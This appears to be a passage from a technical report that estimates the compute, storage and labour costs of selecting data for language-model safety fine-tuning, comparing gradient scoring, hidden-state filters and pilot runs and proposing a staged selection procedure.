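Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) argue in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* that the compute budget should also influence which data a developer picks. In a small artificial experiment, simple data led to a lower loss when training was short, and more complex data led to a lower loss when training was long. If the same happens in safety fine-tuning, a very short pilot could favour simpler datasets than the final run would. One version of their method learns a weight for each source instead of each example, which suits choosing between datasets.

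### The arithmetic for one developer

A common estimate, which Ivison and colleagues use, is two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and six for a training step. Suppose a developer has a model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 candidates of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. A forward pass over the pool then costs

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 8 × 10¹⁷ operations

| Work | Operations |
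|---|---|
| Embedding the pool with a 220-million-parameter model | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Forward pass over the pool | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gradients for the pool | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| One epoch on 5,000 chosen examples | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten pilot fine-tunes on 1,000 examples each | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The gradient pass takes 20 times as much compute as the training run it is meant to improve, and ten times as much as the pilots. With a total budget of 10¹⁸ operations, a developer who selects at random can train on about 41,700 examples. Using the embedder reduces this to about 40,800 and using perplexity reduces it to 8,300, while the gradient pass exceeds the whole budget.

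Pilots and gradients serve different purposes, however. Ten pilots can rank ten datasets, but they can't identify 50 damaging examples within one of them.

Scores that avoid gradients can still take a lot of compute. Running an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier over the pool takes as much compute as a forward pass through the model to be trained. Generating text can take even more. The difficulty score that Gupta and colleagues use needs 64 answers per prompt. If each answer has 200 tokens, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per prompt, more than eight times as many as a gradient for a 500-token example. Generation also adds to measured running times. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), a method that generates one answer per candidate and makes two forward passes took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 for LESS.

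#### Measured costs of safety filters

Real programs also differ in how efficiently they use the hardware. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, timed four safety filters on Alpaca with Llama 3.1 8B. The GPU-hours in the table are the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Filter | Running time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF (hidden states) | 0.5 hours | 1 | 0.5 |
| GradSafe | 5.3 hours | 1 | 5.3 |
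| Harmful-minus-safe gradients | 3 hours | 4 | 12 |
| SEAL | 6 hours | 8 | 48 |

The harmful-minus-safe score took 24 times as many GPU-hours as LARF, although computing a gradient is usually estimated to take only three times as much compute as a forward pass. Computing a separate gradient for every example makes it hard to process large batches, which probably explains much of the extra time. LARF also found damaging examples at least as well in most tests, so a developer has good reason to try scores based on hidden states before those based on gradients.

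### When gradients become affordable

The gradient pass takes ten times as much compute as the pilots only because the pool is large. With 10,000 candidates, the two take the same amount, and with 5,000 the gradient pass takes half as much as the pilots. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) suggests randomly sampling a large pool before computing gradients. *ClusterUCB* (2025) groups similar examples first and computes gradients mostly in the groups that look useful, which gave results comparable to scoring every example.

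A small scoring model reduces the computation further. Computing gradients for the 100,000 candidates with a 0.6-billion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, fewer than the ten pilots. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs, using only the last four blocks of a model this size. The resulting SafeTulu dataset lowered ASR even for a model 13 times as large as the scoring model. But in their separate test on mathematics, shrinking the scoring model reduced the quality of the scores too much, so a developer should check a small model's ranking against a larger one's on a sample.

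Reusing stored gradients helps when the developer plans many runs on the same pool. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), preparing the gradients took about 352 GPU-hours, 11 times as many as the final fine-tune. Making a new selection for a different target or budget then took less than an hour. Spread over 11 runs, the preparation would take as much compute per run as the fine-tuning. This saving disappears if the developer has to recompute the gradients for each model. Methods that filter during training can't save compute this way either. The one by Bach and colleagues adds 51% to the compute for every run.

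#### Gradients for whole datasets

A developer who only wants to rank datasets can compute gradients for a small sample of each. Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, do this and also take account of overlap between datasets. If *gᵢ* is the average gradient of dataset *i* and *g* is that of the target task, they choose weights *wᵢ* that minimise

½ Σ *wᵢwⱼ* (*gᵢ* · *gⱼ*) − λ Σ *wᵢ* (*gᵢ* · *g*)

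with a limit on the total size of the weights. The second sum rewards datasets that help with the target task, and λ controls how much this counts. The first sum penalises giving high weights to datasets with similar gradients. With 64 examples from each of ten datasets, the gradients would cost about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a single pilot.

These scores may be too inaccurate to replace pilots. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 56 combinations of three languages and compared the actual improvement in Danish with the improvement their scores predicted. The rank correlation was −0.13 when they computed the scores from single-step gradients. It rose to 0.40 when they replaced each dataset's gradient with the change in the model's parameters after fine-tuning on that dataset, but this version requires training on each dataset, much as a pilot does. The 56 combinations also came from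 only eight languages, and none of the tests measured safety.

### Storage, evaluation and labour

Storage is rarely the main constraint. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) reports 23 megabytes for the embeddings of 7,473 examples. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about 0.3 gigabytes. Yin and Rush report 17.7 gigabytes for the compressed gradients of their pool.

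Evaluation can take much more compute than selection. Suppose the developer tests each pilot on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, with 100 tokens per request and 300 per answer, and an 8-billion-parameter classifier judges the results. This adds about 10¹⁶ operations to the 2.4 × 10¹⁶ needed to train the pilot. With three random seeds for each of ten datasets, training and evaluation together take about 10¹⁸ operations. This is no longer a tenth of the compute needed for the gradient pass, but it is still less than half.

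GCG, an attack that searches for harmful wording, takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per request if it runs for 500 steps and tries 512 versions of a 100-token text at each step. That is more than training all ten pilots takes, so it makes sense to test pilots with plain requests and ready-made jailbreaks, and to use GCG only on the final candidates.

For a pool this small, labour may cost more than compute. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the gradient pass in under two hours, although real programs often run more slowly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained many small prompt-safety classifiers, and all of its computing came to 109 GPU-hours and $88.60. Reading 200 examples from each of ten datasets, at one minute per example, would take 33 hours. A developer with little time might reasonably run more pilots and read fewer examples, but should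 still read some, because an automatic judge can make the same mistake in every pilot.

### A staged procedure

Given these costs, it makes sense to run the cheap checks first so that the expensive methods have less data to process. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, and its thresholds are rules of thumb. It is written for a developer who has ten safety datasets with 100,000 examples in total and needs 5,000 for the final run.

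The developer first removes duplicates within and between datasets, empty or cut-off responses, and data whose licence forbids the intended use. The developer should also remove prompts that appear in the safety tests, since training on them would make the ASR look better than it is. Removing near-duplicates needs care, because a harmless question and its harmful counterpart can differ by only a word or two.

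The next step is to compute the descriptors separately for prompts and responses. Running a safety classifier on 500 random examples from each dataset gives an estimate of the share of harmful requests that have compliant answers. This takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, a twentieth of what classifying the full pool would take. The standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points if all the sampled requests are harmful.

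The developer should use these results only to drop clear failures. If a dataset contains many compliant answers to harmful requests, the developer has good reason to reject it or rewrite its responses. Little evidence connects descriptors such as the Vendi score to safety, so a slightly lower score doesn't justify either step. The developer then sets quotas for harm categories, languages and harmless counterparts, and initially fills them at random.

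#### Pilots on the shortlist

Each pilot should start from the same model and train on the same number of examples. If the final run will include general data, the pilots should too, in the same proportion. A developer could run one pilot for each of the ten datasets, two more for each of the best three, and three for a random mixture of all ten. These 19 runs, including evaluation, would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a quarter of what the gradient pass takes. Dropping weak datasets at the descriptor stage would reduce this further.

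Training settings can change which dataset ranks highest. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 pretraining datasets and found that a small change in the learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets. Training the small models with a very low learning rate raised the rank correlation between their results and those of larger, carefully tuned models to above 0.95. At a low learning rate, the ranking depends mostly on how well the training data's gradients match the test data's, and less on the curvature of the loss.

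The advice comes from experiments that measured pretraining loss, so it may not carry over to ASR. A pilot with a very low learning rate might not change any refusals. The developer could instead measure each pilot's loss on a set of reference refusals, then repeat the best few pilots at the planned learning rate to measure ASR and over-refusal.

Separate pilots also can't show whether two good datasets teach the model the same thing. Before combining the top two, the developer should compare a pilot on the mixture with a pilot on the same number of examples from the better dataset alone.

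#### Choosing examples, if necessary

Scoring individual examples is worthwhile only if the pilots leave a choice that can't be made by selecting datasets and setting quotas. For instance, a developer may need a mathematics dataset that makes the model less safe, and want to remove only its most damaging examples. The first scores to try are those based on hidden states, followed by gradients from a small model. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that, with the same selection rule, gradients led to better results than hidden states or embeddings on most of its general tasks, so they may still help where scores that need less compute fail.

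| Stage | Move on when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the pool | Another pass removes less than 1% of the data | Harmless counterparts disappear as "duplicates" |
| Compute descriptors | New samples give nearly the same values | The ranking changes with the embedder |
| Drop clear failures | Every remaining dataset meets limits set in advance | Many rejected examples look sound when read |
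| Set quotas | Every category has its minimum number | Only poor or repetitive examples can fill a quota |
| Run pilots | The leaders stay ahead with new seeds, or the gaps are too small to matter | The order changes with the seed or learning rate, or ASR falls only because over-refusal rises |
| Score examples | A further round of selection brings no clear gain | The selection does no better than a random one, or removes mostly refusals |

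The developer can end the process once a random selection from the remaining data meets the targets for both ASR and over-refusal, because further selection would then improve little.

#### Keeping a random baseline

Random selection is a strong baseline. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared it with five difficulty-based methods and found it consistently competitive and often the best. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, it was competitive on a coding task when the budget was large, but often did worse than targeted methods when the budget was small. Scoring is therefore more likely to help a developer who is choosing a few hundred examples than one who is choosing most of the pool.

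The random selection should have the same size and quotas as the scored one. Otherwise, the developer could credit the score with an improvement that came from the quotas. If both ASRs are near 20% and each comes from a separate set of 400 requests, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Using the same requests for both models usually makes the comparison more precise. If the scored selection has no clear lead after several seeds, the developer should use the random one and spend the remaining budget on better responses or on harms that the pool doesn't cover.
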